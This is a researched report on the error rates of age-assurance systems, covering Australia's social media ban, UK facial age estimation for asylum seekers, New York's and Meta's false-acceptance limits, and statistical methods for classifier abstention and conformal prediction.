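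Also in October, communications minister Anika Wells said the commissioner was using her powers to prepare a case (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*, citing Bloomberg). The expected targets were Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube.

On 3 November the High Court began hearing challenges to the ban by Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group. Both argue that it interferes with the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. Reddit also raises privacy concerns and argues that it doesn't belong in the same category as the other platforms.

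These records contain very little information about adults and older teenagers who lost accounts by mistake. eSafety surveyed children aged 10 to 15 and their parents, so its survey couldn't identify a 16-year-old whose account a platform had wrongly removed. The removal total includes every account that a platform judged to belong to someone under 16, whether or not the platform was right, so it doesn't show how many removals were mistakes. If 2% of about five million removals were wrong, 100,000 accounts would have belonged to people who were old enough, but the real share could be much lower or higher. eSafety wants platforms to have fair and accessible appeals that can cope with more demand, and the number of successful appeals would give a minimum for the number of wrongful removals.

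### Age estimates for asylum seekers

The UK government wants immigration officers to use facial age estimation when they doubt the age of asylum seekers who say they are children and have no documents. According to *Facial age estimation* (2026), a guide the Home Office published in May, the department is testing the software this year and aims to introduce it at the border in 2027. The evidence so far therefore consists of tests on photographs and the record of officers working without the software.

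Officers currently judge age by appearance and demeanour. They treat someone who claims to be a child as an adult only if two officers independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" they are significantly over 18. In other doubtful cases, officers refer the person to a local authority as a child, often for a fuller assessment.

According to *Classified Before Heard*, a legal analysis (Jha, 2026), a child judged to be an adult goes into adult accommodation, may face detention, and loses safeguards such as having a responsible adult at the asylum interview. The child cannot appeal the initial decision and can only seek judicial review. The UK Supreme Court upheld the policy in 2021, reasoning that people should deal with mistakes by challenging individual decisions. Such a challenge is difficult for a teenager who has just arrived and usually hasn't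 spoken to a lawyer.

Mistaking a child for an adult on a website gives the child access to restricted material, while at the border it takes away the child's protection. Mistaking an adult for a child is also more serious at the border than on most websites, since it may place the adult in a school or a children's home. Incentives differ too, because a 17-year-old visiting a pornography site wants to look older, while an adult seeking asylum may want to look younger.

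Officers wrongly classified 755 children as adults in 2025, according to Home Office figures uncovered by the Helen Bamber Foundation, a charity, and reported in Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies*. The error rate is harder to establish. GB News' *Asylum seekers' ages to be checked using AI tool* reports that 17% of the people whom officers judged to be adults in the second half of 2025 later turned out to be children, with more cases still awaiting reassessment. Biometric Update instead describes the 17% as people wrongly identified as children.

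An official inspection produced a much higher figure. Its sample of decisions from 2023–24 included 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults and whose cases local authorities later decided. The authorities concluded that 22 of them (76%) were children. That figure is likely to overstate the error rate among everyone judged to be an adult, because the cases that reach a local authority are probably the more doubtful ones. The 17% may understate it, since some children never manage to challenge the decision.

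### The Home Office's own tests

The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained a leaked April 2025 Home Office evaluation of seven age-estimation algorithms. The Home Office had tested them on 2.5 million images, mostly visa and residence permit photographs. On average, even the best supplier's software estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. Its average error was twice as large for men and boys from sub-Saharan Africa as for other groups, and it reached 4.6 years for girls from the region. In 2025, sub-Saharan Africa was the most common region of origin among asylum seekers whose age officers questioned.

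Only about 500 people in the test had photographs from their first encounter with officials, which is when officers would use the software. Those pictures were "routinely worse" than pictures of the same people taken months later. The Home Office suspected that stress and hard journeys also make faces look older, but it couldn't separate this from the effect of bad photographs.

In May 2026 the Home Office awarded a £322,000 contract to Cognitec. It is unclear whether Cognitec was the best supplier in the leaked evaluation, so Lighthouse Reports analysed NIST's results for the company's latest algorithm. With a threshold of 18, the algorithm classified more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults in border photographs and more than a third in better-quality office photographs. The two-thirds figure comes from the NIST data, although Jha attributes it to the leaked evaluation.

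A higher challenge age would protect more children, though not equally. With a challenge age of 18, a 16-year-old from West Africa is more than twice as likely as one from Eastern Europe to be classified as an adult. With a challenge age of 24, far fewer children in both groups are misclassified, but the ratio rises to more than ten to one. The Home Office's guide says the software can allow a margin of error like the one officers use, but doesn't specify its size. A shop can ask anyone who looks under 25 for a passport, but these asylum seekers have no documents, so people have to make a slower assessment instead.

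### The charities' objections and the government's reply

Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls for the government to scrap the plan because the software performed worse on Africans in the Home Office's own tests. Cognitec replied to Lighthouse Reports that every algorithm in NIST's tests shows such differences, that its own bias is low compared with software of similar accuracy, and that it is working to reduce that bias. The comparison may be a good reason to choose Cognitec over another supplier, but it doesn't show that the technology should be used.

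Others worry about what officers will do with the estimates. According to The News International's *AI age checks risk 'adultifying' refugee children* (2026), Maddie Harris of the charity Humans for Rights Network called the software a cheap way to legitimise decisions that officials make anyway. Jha worries that the estimate would come before a social worker is involved and before anyone considers the asylum claim, and that it would help determine whether the person goes through the system as a child or an adult. Jha adds that, because the government calls the tool "assistive", most rules for high-risk AI wouldn't cover it.

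The Home Office says that many of these concerns are based on misunderstandings. It says officers would make every decision and would not use the software if they were already satisfied that someone was a child. It told Lighthouse Reports that people whose age is uncertain will always be treated as children until a further assessment, and that the National Physical Laboratory will independently review its trials.

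This addresses the concern that software will decide by itself, but people tend to trust a computer's estimate over their own judgment, a problem known as automation bias. A researcher at Human Rights Watch raised it in Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*.

The government has a reasonable argument for using the software, because officers misjudged 755 children without it. If a low estimate could stop officers from treating someone as an adult, and high estimates were ignored, the software could reduce that number but not increase it. The guide doesn't propose this limit. It says the estimates will give staff "greater confidence", which would help when an estimate is right but could harm a 16-year-old whose age the software estimates at 22. Officers and the software both judge age from the face, so they are likely to misjudge the same children.

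A useful trial would compare officers' decisions with and without the software, on people whose ages could later be established. The leaked evaluation tested only the algorithms. The Home Office refused a request to release it, saying officials needed a "safe space" to debate the issue. It had also disbanded its scientific advisory committee on age assessment days before announcing the plan. One former member, the statistician Tim Cole, suspects this was because the committee would have been "quite damning". In October the campaign group Foxglove said in *Email Shabana Mahmood* (2026) that the Home Secretary was still refusing to publish the official impact assessments.

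### Errors that nobody reports

Complaints show that a mistake happens but not how often. The "more than a few" adults TechRadar mentioned would be consistent with a false rejection rate of one in a million or one in twenty, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many adults it checked or how many of those it misclassified didn't complain.

People mostly report mistakes that harm them. An adult whom OpenAI moves to the teen version gets an email and loses features, while a 15-year-old who passes as an adult gets no notice and has reason not to report it. Public complaints about websites are therefore mainly about false rejections, even if false acceptances are more common. In asylum cases, the reported errors are mainly children judged to be adults, because they have a strong reason to challenge the decision and adults judged to be children don't.

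Surveys can find some of the hidden cases. eSafety asked children and learned that some had passed an age check, which no count of complaints would have shown. But children may not admit to lying, and many won't know why a platform let them stay.

Companies also choose which numbers to publish, so those numbers may make a system look better than it normally is. Roblox's safety chief gave an error in years but not the share of children whom the software puts in the wrong age group, and Meta promised more removals without saying how many would be mistakes. Leaks are biased too, because people usually leak documents that they find alarming, so the 12% for ChatGPT may be worse than the system's normal performance.

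A company could measure both errors by drawing a random sample of accounts, including ones its software had never flagged, and verifying the owners' ages independently. But it would have to ask many people to prove their age when the software had given no reason to doubt it, and those who refused might be the users it most needed to count.

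## Error limits written into rules and settlements

Companies rarely publish the error rates of their age checks, but New York and a large group of US states have now set limits on those rates. The limits indicate which mistakes officials count and how many they will tolerate. Both sets of limits cover how often a minor may pass as an adult, but not how often a check may mistake an adult for a minor.

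### What New York and the Meta settlement allow

New York's Attorney General issued final rules under the SAFE for Kids Act on 28 July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027. They apply to platforms whose users spend at least 20% of their time on personalised feeds, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. These platforms must establish that a New York user is an adult, or get a parent's consent, before showing that user a personalised feed.

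Meta agreed to its error limits in August 2026 to settle claims that Facebook and Instagram encourage compulsive use. The settlement lasts ten years and covers Washington DC, four territories and every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas. It still needed court approval on 26 August, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* reports that a federal judge has since entered it as a consent judgment, a binding court order.

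The table gives the highest false acceptance rate each allows.

| Age | New York | Meta, commercial methods | Meta's own methods, year 1 | Meta's own methods, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% | Separate terms | Separate terms | Separate terms |
| 8 to 12 | 1% | Separate terms | Separate terms | Separate terms |
| 13 | 1% | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| 14 and 15 | 2% | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| 16 | 8% | 10% | 14% | 10% |
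| 17 | 15% | 10% | 14% | 10% |

A commercial method, such as face estimation, is one that another company developed and licenses to customers. These methods must meet their limits within a year of the settlement's effective date, so the limits can't bind Meta before late August 2027. If Meta builds or buys something functionally identical to a commercial method, the stricter commercial limits apply. The looser limits therefore mainly cover methods that only Meta could build, such as inference from activity on its own platforms.

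Summaries of the settlement tend to blur this distinction. The digital rights group EFF (2026) reproduces the relevant clauses but summarises them as a 3% limit for ages 13 to 15 on both kinds of method within two years, whereas the agreement sets a 5% limit for Meta's own methods in the second year.

New York is stricter about younger teenagers. The settlement's 10% limit is lower than New York's limit for 17-year-olds, but it applies to 16- and 17-year-olds combined. If a test included equal numbers of each, a method that passed 4% of 16-year-olds and 16% of 17-year-olds would meet the settlement's limit but break New York's limit for 17-year-olds.

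In a test with equal numbers of each age from 13 to 17, New York's limits would let a method pass 5.6% of minors as adults. The settlement would allow 5.8% for commercial methods. For Meta's own methods, it would allow 9.8% at first and 7% later.

The settlement's limits also exclude circumvention. If a 15-year-old passes because the software overestimates her age, that counts as an error, but if she passes by wearing make-up to fool it, that presumably doesn't. Meta would find it hard to tell these two cases apart among real users, so the limits are much easier to check in a controlled test. New York instead pairs its limits with a requirement to detect 98% of circumvention attempts.

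### Whether an inconclusive result counts as an error

Accounts of New York's rules differ on whether an inconclusive result counts against a method. The answer depends on which of two limits one means.

The "accuracy minimum" limits false acceptances and does not count inconclusive results, according to the definition Biometric Update quotes from the final rules. The "total accuracy minimum" applies the same percentages to false acceptances and inconclusive results combined. Rescorla and Cooper explain that the proposed rules required every method to meet the first limit and each platform to offer at least one method that met the second. The final rules keep both limits, according to Inside Privacy.

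Suppose a tester tries a method on 1,000 17-year-olds. The method wrongly passes 100, classifies 700 as minors and gives no answer for 200. The 100 false acceptances are 12.5% of the 800 who got an answer, so the method meets the 15% accuracy minimum. But the false acceptances and inconclusive results together make up 30% of all 1,000, so it fails the total accuracy minimum. A platform could still use this method if it also offered one that met both minimums.

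The second limit matters because New York lets a platform presume that some users are adults when every method is inconclusive. PRIVO's *New York's SAFE for Kids Act* explains that a platform can use this presumption only if one of its methods meets the total accuracy minimum. Without that condition, a platform could choose methods that rarely give a conclusive result and then treat most of its minors as adults.

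The proposed rules were unclear about people whose estimated age falls between the legal age and the challenge age. For example, a platform with a challenge age of 21 might estimate that a 17-year-old is 19. Rescorla and Cooper couldn't tell whether the rules treated this as inconclusive or as a finding that the user was a minor, although the proposal's examples suggested the latter.

The difference could decide whether face estimation can meet the total accuracy minimum. If such results are inconclusive, raising the challenge age doesn't help, because each 17-year-old who is no longer falsely accepted gets an inconclusive result instead. False acceptances and inconclusive results together still equal the share of 17-year-olds whom the software estimates to be 18 or over. Rescorla and Cooper put that share above 25% even for the best algorithms NIST tested, and the limit is 15%.

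If such results count as classifying the user as a minor, face software can meet both limits with a high enough challenge age, and the adults it stops would count towards neither limit. Rescorla and Cooper prefer to call these results inconclusive, but they would also replace the total accuracy minimum with the collective maximum failure rate described earlier.

### Annual certification

New York's rules require an accredited outside body to certify each method every year. According to Inside Privacy, the testing covers false acceptances, false rejections, inconclusive results, circumvention and data security, among other things. Platforms must keep the results for at least ten years. They must also keep monthly counts for each method, such as how many people tried it and how many users the platform reclassified from adult to minor.

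*Implementation of the New York SAFE for Kids Act* (2026), which Age Check Certification Scheme published a week before the final rules, describes the company as the only accredited body then offering certification against the two standards that the rules name. The company advised new applicants to apply within 30 days of the rules' publication and said it couldn't guarantee that late applicants would have a certificate in time. A platform may therefore have to choose from the methods that one company had time to test, rather than from all the methods accurate enough to qualify.

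A certificate also depends on the test's settings and the people tested. Software tested at a challenge age of 25 might meet New York's limits easily but fail them on a platform that uses 20. The Age Check Certification Scheme says it will verify that the certificate matches the method as the platform deploys it. Rescorla and Cooper wanted the rules to require every report to state the challenge age and describe the test data precisely.

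Rescorla and Cooper also found the proposed standard for sample sizes technically unsound. It called for "statistically significant results", but statistical significance is for testing a hypothesis, not for measuring a single rate. It also used New York's population as a baseline, but when the population is much larger than the sample, precision depends on the size of the sample. They suggested requiring a stated margin of error at a stated confidence level.

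Sample size could easily determine which methods pass. A method that wrongly accepts 17% of 17-year-olds should fail, but in a test of 200 of them it would score 15% or less about a quarter of the time. The limit for the youngest children requires a much larger test. To be 95% confident that a method passes no more than 0.1% of children under eight, a tester would need to try it on about 3,000 of them without a single error.

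### How the limits compare with measured performance

Face estimation can meet these limits if the challenge age is high enough. At a challenge age of 25, seven of the eight algorithms in the earlier table of NIST's August 2025 results would have met New York's limits for 14- and 17-year-olds, while Neurotechnology's algorithm would have exceeded both.

A platform that wanted to turn away as few adults as possible could use a lower threshold. The bell-curve software from the earlier examples would meet all of New York's limits at a challenge age of about 21.7. The 2% limit for 15-year-olds sets this threshold. Only about 8% of people aged 17 and a half would pass at that age setting, well under the 15% allowed, so loosening the limit for 17-year-olds further would not reduce the number of adults turned away. The settlement's limits for commercial methods would require a challenge age of about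 20.9.

At a threshold of 21.7 years, the software stops many adults near the age limit, including 85% of people aged 18 and a half and 52% of those aged 21 and a half. This setting would comply fully with New York's limits but send most 18-year-olds to another check.

The comparison with NIST's results is rough, because a commercial product may reject dark selfies, and New York's accuracy minimum wouldn't count those images. Poor pictures that the product doesn't reject could still push it over the limit. Yoti's software passed about a fifth of girls aged 14 to 17 on border webcam photographs, even at a challenge age of 25, so it must have passed more than 15% of girls of at least one of those ages.

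A method can also meet a limit overall but exceed it for a particular group, as Innovatrics' software did for 17-year-old girls born in East Africa. The NYC Health Department (2025) supported New York's approach of setting different limits for different ages, but warned that false acceptance rates could vary widely with sex, ethnicity and image quality. A limit on the average rate for each age doesn't prevent this variation.

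The comparison is even weaker for Meta's own methods because Meta hasn't published their error rates. The closest public figure for a similar system is from OpenAI, whose age prediction reportedly misclassified 12% of minors as adults at times. Meta's first-year limits would allow 9.8% if the test included equal numbers of minors of each age, but a 12% error rate could still comply if most of them were 16 or 17. The services also have different data about their users, so Meta's software may do better or worse than OpenAI's.

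### No limit on false rejections

New York's Attorney General considered limiting false rejections and decided a limit was unnecessary. According to Rescorla and Cooper, the reasoning was that platforms already have an incentive to help as many users as possible prove their age. This argument has some merit, since a platform that relies on personalised feeds presumably loses money when it withholds them from adults.

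Rescorla and Cooper reply that platforms also have to consider the cost and complexity of offering several methods and helping users through them. Raising a threshold costs a platform very little, while adding a method means paying a supplier and having the method certified every year. A platform breaks the law if it fails to meet the false acceptance limit, but loses only some of adults' attention if it turns too many of them away. In its commentary on the final rules, the Knight-Georgetown Institute concludes that the lack of a limit on false rejections gives platforms an incentive to choose methods that are more likely to reject adults.

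Young adults would be the most affected, and other methods don't reliably help them. Verifymy sells a check that infers age from an email address. According to the company's own white paper, which Rescorla and Cooper cite, the check failed to confirm 11% of men and 18% of women aged 18 to 24 as adults. It failed more often for people aged 25 to 29, at 25% of men and 23% of women. In the Australian test, Yoti's face software rejected 50% of 19-year-olds and 32% of 20-year-olds, but nobody aged 22 or over.

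EFF makes a similar objection to the Meta settlement, which sets no maximum for adults misclassified as minors and requires only that they can appeal. A misclassified adult would lose much more under this settlement than under New York's rules. In New York, the adult loses the personalised feed but can still use the platform. On Facebook and Instagram, an adult in a teen account would lose access from midnight to 6 a.m., except for messages, and would be limited to two hours a day across both services, not counting longer videos. Only a linked parent can loosen most of these restrictions, which does not help a misclassified adult.

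Teen accounts also limit what people can see. EFF points out that Meta has used one of the relevant content policies, on restricted goods and services, to justify removing information about abortion medication. An adult whom Meta mistook for a 16-year-old could therefore lose access to medical information.

EFF opposes mandatory age checks altogether, not only their errors. It believes even a perfectly accurate system would threaten anonymity. The settlement requires Meta to keep monitoring adult accounts for signs that their owners are minors. A limit on false rejections wouldn't answer EFF's objection, and might strengthen it if Meta collected more data to meet the limit.

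The Knight-Georgetown Institute accepts that governments will require age checks and wants to improve the rules. A separate limit on false rejections for each method would rule out face estimation, because software that keeps out most 17-year-olds will also stop most 18-year-olds. Rescorla and Cooper's collective maximum failure rate avoids this by covering all of a platform's methods together. They left the percentage blank because they thought there wasn't enough evidence from real use to choose one.

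New York's certification tests should produce some of that evidence, because they measure false rejections even though the rules don't limit them. But platforms won't have to publish the reports, so unless the Attorney General releases the results, outsiders will be no better able to propose a limit in 2028 than they were in 2025.

### The case for strict limits

The states argue mainly that social media harms children and that companies haven't protected them on their own. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, blames harmful social media use for "a mental health crisis" among the state's minors. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that her office welcomed platforms' voluntary age checks as proof that such checks are feasible and affordable, but said they hadn't protected minors as well as the Act requires. Common Sense Media (2026) and other child-safety groups strongly supported the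 final rules.

If the harm is as serious as the states believe, it makes sense to treat the two errors differently. A 14-year-old who passes as an adult loses every protection in the rules and is unlikely to report the mistake, while an adult taken for a minor can appeal. This argument is fairly convincing for New York, where the adult loses little before an appeal is decided, but weaker for the Meta settlement, under which a mistake can shut an adult out for part of every night.

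New York's limits also make some allowance for adults. If the state's only aim were to keep minors out, it wouldn't let a method pass 15% of 17-year-olds. Verifymy's chief operating officer, Andy Lulham, called the limits for 16- and 17-year-olds "pragmatic" because they reflect the need for checks to be easy for adults too. His company would benefit from the rules, since they allow email checks like the one it sells.

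Some officials think the Meta settlement requires too little of the company. New Mexico's Attorney General says it omits protections his state had already won from Meta at trial (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

### Standards without numbers

The UK requires some services to use age checks that are "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. Ofcom's guidance lists four criteria for these checks (technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness) but sets no maximum error rate for any of them. Ofcom also expects services to deal with circumvention methods that children can easily use.

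This approach can account for things that New York's percentages leave out, such as unequal error rates between ethnic groups. It also lets Ofcom expect more as the technology improves, without new legislation. But a website can't be sure in advance whether letting 5% of 17-year-olds through is acceptable, and Ofcom may have to argue about what "effective" means before it can penalise anyone. Biometric Update argues that the term needs "clear statistical parameters", and reports that Ofcom now has to refine its definition. Age-check vendors had already praised New York's proposal for its specific numbers, according to another Biometric Update article.

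The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of UK regulators that includes Ofcom, has explored whether providers could state a single overall accuracy figure. It thought this could help people unfamiliar with the technology, if providers also gave error rates, fairness measures and other details. The figure would be a poor legal standard without those details.

Utah's Minor Protection in Social Media Act of 2024 required social media companies to identify whether a user was a minor with at least 95% accuracy. If accuracy means the share of all users classified correctly, it depends heavily on how many users are minors. On a service where 5% of users are minors, for example, software that classified everyone as an adult would be 95% accurate.

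Even when a service has more minors, software that protects them less can have higher overall accuracy. The service described earlier, with 100,000 minors among its million accounts, wrongly passes 12% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults. It makes 57,000 mistakes, so it is 94.3% accurate and would fail. If it instead passed 40% of minors and flagged 1% of adults, it would make 49,000 mistakes, and its 95.1% accuracy would meet the standard. Utah's approach does at least count adults whom the software mistakes for minors, unlike New York's and Meta's limits.

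No company has had to meet the 95% requirement. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued, and a federal judge blocked the law in September 2024, shortly before it was due to take effect. The judge blocked it because it probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, not because of the 95% figure.

New York's rules now face the same kind of challenge. NetChoice sued in November 2026 on First Amendment grounds, according to Dickerson (2026) in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*. It objects that every user would have to give platforms sensitive information so they can screen out minors, which would create a new target for data breaches. *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026) reports that NetChoice wants a federal judge to block the rules before they take effect on 25 January.

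## What to do when the classifier is unsure

A classifier can abstain instead of labeling a user an adult or a minor. The service can then ask for more evidence or fall back on a default. Both options have drawbacks, which affect some groups of users more than others.

### When a further check is worth the trouble

Under Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow worked out in 1970, a classifier should abstain when the expected penalty for its best answer is higher than the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for every mistake and 0.2 for abstaining, a classifier choosing between two answers should answer only when one of them is more than 80% likely (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). If the penalty for abstaining is above 0.5, it should never abstain, because the expected penalty for choosing the more likely answer is at most 0.5.

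Suppose, as before, that letting a minor through carries a loss of 10 and restricting an adult a loss of 1, and that a further check is always right but carries a loss of 0.2.

| Chance that the user is a minor | Cost of treating as an adult | Cost of restricting | Cost of a check | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.20 | Treat as an adult |
| 15% | 1.50 | 0.85 | 0.20 | Check |
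| 90% | 9.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Restrict |

The check has the lowest expected loss for anyone whose chance of being a minor is between 2% and 80%. Real checks make mistakes. If this one passes 3% of minors and rejects 10% of adults, its expected loss for the user in the middle row rises to 0.33, still much less than 0.85.

The cost of a check also differs from person to person, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule that allows for this. For someone who has to order a passport first, the check might cost 0.6, which would make it worthwhile only between 6% and 40%. A service seldom knows who has a passport, but it can make checks easier for everyone by offering several kinds.

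Like the earlier cost formula, Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs poorly when the probabilities are badly wrong and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

Athar and colleagues measured the effect of abstaining near age 18 in their Aadhaar system. When the software had to decide every case, it misclassified 5.7% of minors as adults and 2.4% of adults as minors. When it sent anyone with an estimate within 1.8 years of 18 to a document check, those rates fell to 2.2% and 0.8%. The lower rates exclude the results of the document checks, so they are not error rates for the whole system.

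### Age ranges with a stated coverage

Some software that estimates age from a face also reports a standard deviation to show how uncertain the estimate is. *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* (2026) assumes a bell curve and converts the two numbers into a probability that the person is an adult. For an estimate of 20 with a standard deviation of 3 years, the probability is 75%. The standard deviation may be too small, though, because the software can be overconfident. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, warn that such figures aren't necessarily reliable, however much data the developer has.

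Conformal prediction sets the range around an age estimate using the software's measured errors rather than its own confidence score. The developer runs the finished software on people of known age who were not in its training data and records the size of each error. If 90% of the errors are no larger than 4.9 years, the software reports each new user's age as its estimate plus or minus 4.9 years. At least 90% of new users will then have a true age inside their range, apart from a small correction for sample size. This holds even for very inaccurate software, although its ranges will be too wide to be useful. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest calibrating on about 1,000 people, after which the ranges typically contain the true age of between 88% and 92% of users.

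For the bell-curve software described earlier, this margin is 4.9 years. Someone it estimates to be 24 gets a range of 19.1 to 28.9 and passes. Someone it estimates to be 21 gets a range of 16.1 to 25.9, which includes 18, so the service should ask for more evidence. With a fixed margin, this rule is the same as a challenge age of 22.9. A 17-and-a-half-year-old passes 3.6% of the time and younger children pass less often, so the 90% doesn't mean that 10% of minors pass.

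Venema, De Luca and colleagues (2026), in *A practical artificial intelligence framework for legal age estimation*, applied the method to CT scans of the collarbone, which forensic experts use to judge whether someone without documents is an adult. They counted a person as an adult only if the whole estimated age range was above 18.

| Coverage | Margin in years | Minors correctly kept below 18 | Adults recognised as adults |
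|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 26% | 96% |
| 60% | 1.4 | 82% | 82% |
| 80% | 2.1 | 92% | 72% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 97% | 62% |
| 95% | 3.7 | 100% | 52% |
| 99% | 5.6 | 100% | 15% |

The 100% figures are based on only 38 minors, so the true error rate could be as high as about 8%. The scans also came from people who had died, and Venema and colleagues want tests on living people before anyone relies on the results. Still, the table shows how much caution would burden adults, nearly half of whom would need some other way to prove their age at 95% coverage.

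Coverage is an average over everyone. In an extreme example from Angelopoulos and Bates, the ranges are always right for a group that makes up 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10%, so overall coverage is still the promised 90%. Groups A and B from earlier are a milder case. If B makes up a fifth of users, a margin of 5.4 years covers 90% of all users, but 93% of group A and only 79% of group B.

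The remedy is to calibrate separately for each group, which *With Malice Towards None* (2019) proposed as "equalized coverage". Group A would get a margin of 4.9 years and group B a margin of 7.0 years. In a medical application, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) found that ranges calibrated on all participants together covered too few Black and Asian participants, and that calibrating by group fixed this by widening their ranges. In an age check, a wider range sends more of the group's adults to a further check. The service must also know each user's group, which raises the legal and practical problems described earlier.

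A service can avoid that trouble, though not the disparity, by calibrating on minors alone. If it sets the threshold so that 95% of a sample of minors fall below it, about 5% of minors will pass as adults, whatever share of users they make up. Either way, the guarantee holds only if future users resemble the sample, and minors who wear make-up or inject a fake video don't.

### Who gets an answer and who doesn't

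Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstention often hurts the people whom a classifier serves worst, even though it removes doubtful cases.

Jones and colleagues used five collections of photographs, X-rays and text, each with a misleading clue that usually goes with the right answer. In the chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung usually have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who haven't been treated yet. The researchers trained ordinary models, made them abstain on more and more of their least confident cases, and tracked accuracy for each group.

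Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the model abstained more. On celebrity photographs, where the model had to recognise hair colour and the misleading clue was sex, accuracy for the worst-served group fell. On sentence pairs, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst-served group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but raised the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. In general, the worst-served group would have done better if the same abstentions had been spread evenly across all groups.

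This is because models are often wrong with high confidence about the group they classify least accurately. Suppose a model is right about 40 of every 100 people in a group, and its confidence follows a bell curve centred slightly on the wrong side. If it answers only when its confidence is very high, it might answer for 34 of them and be right about 11, so its accuracy drops from 40% to 32%. If the software classified a boy as 25 with high confidence because of his stubble, he would never reach a further check.

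Jones and colleagues got much better results by training models to minimise the error of the worst-performing group instead of the average error. Abstention then helped every group, although small gaps remained on two datasets. This method needs group labels only during training.

Changing how the software measures its confidence is easier but less dependable. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) compared two confidence measures in models that match pictures to descriptions. The first is the gap between the two best-matching descriptions, and the second is the strength of the best match alone. On photographs of birds, with the models meant to answer about 80% of the time, the first measure left one group's answer rate 13 to 22 percentage points below average. The second reduced this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points, though the overall error rate rose by about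 2 points. On photographs of everyday objects, the second measure raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. For one model, it did worse than adding random noise to the first measure, which also evens out abstentions.

An audit of how often a classifier abstains can easily compare the wrong groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested software that predicts whether pupils will answer questions correctly and set it to abstain 20% of the time. The software abstained on 19% to 22% of cases for every gender, but on 15% to 18% for younger school years and 22% to 29% for older ones. An age check will almost certainly abstain most around the age limit, so finding equal rates for men and women would reveal little about how often it abstains for 18-year-olds.

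*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that abstention is far from neutral because uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes using evidence from broader groups to decide about small ones, and abstaining only where the evidence rules out every consistent answer. It also cites a result in favour of abstention, which shows that some fairness criteria can't always be met if a classifier must answer every time.

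### Three defaults for uncertain users

In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would default to its restrictive teen version when the classifier is unsure of a user's age. But the Youth AI Safety Institute's test accounts, registered with adult birth dates, stayed in the adult version for days. OpenAI's software apparently gives considerable weight to the stated birth date, so the default may apply less often than the announcement suggests.

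Under its settlement, Meta must treat users it hasn't assessed after 14 days as teenagers, with separate protections for those who say they are adults (Greene, *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*, 2026). This gives Meta a reason to assess people promptly, since it earns less from an adult who can use its apps for only two hours a day. Meta has six months from late August 2026 to change its products (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, 2026), so there is probably no record yet of how many adults are treated as teenagers under this rule.

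New York sets different defaults before and after an age check. Platforms must treat users as minors until they take one, as Rescorla and Cooper note. If every method is then inconclusive, the platform may presume that the user is an adult, as described earlier. This presumption doesn't cover someone who refuses to show an identity document, but that person can appeal if the other methods were inconclusive, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute.

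The first two defaults produce more false rejections, while New York's presumption produces more false acceptances. The choice matters more if minors are more likely than adults to get an inconclusive result, for instance because they have few records or cover the camera on purpose. Suppose 20% of minors and 5% of adults get one, and a tenth of users are minors. Minors then make up 31% of the inconclusive cases. Using the invented figures in the earlier table of features, a 31% chance that a user is a minor justifies switching off night-time notifications and graphic roleplay, but not public posting.

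A restrictive default is defensible if adults lose little and can quickly get it back. Presuming adulthood is easier to defend when someone has tried every age check the service offers and would otherwise be locked out. That presumption would be a bad default for a pornography site, where a 14-year-old has a strong incentive to produce an inconclusive result. Neither default has to cover the whole account, so a service could block only the riskiest features for a user whose age is uncertain.

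### Kinds of further check

| Check | Accuracy | Who can't use it | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second estimate | Poor near the age limit | People who look young or have few records | A face scan, or a search of records |
| Identity document | High, if the check catches fakes and borrowed documents | People without one, including many teenagers | Name, address and photograph |
| Parent | Depends on the parent's honesty | Adults, and teenagers who can't ask a parent | The parent must prove their own age |
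| Device or app-store signal | No better than the age on the device | People with old or shared devices | One company holds the age of every user |

A second estimate is most useful if it relies on different evidence from the first. Photographs of the back of the hand are one option, for instance when a headset covers the person's face. The best model in *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* had a mean absolute error of 5.8 years. With errors of that size, a person estimated to be 40 is almost certainly an adult, but a person estimated to be 20 has only roughly a 60% chance of being one. The check could therefore clear many older adults but would hardly help students.

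Camera checks fail some people whatever their age, and asking them for another selfie doesn't help. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) mentions people who can't hold a steady pose, and people with facial paralysis or unusual facial features.

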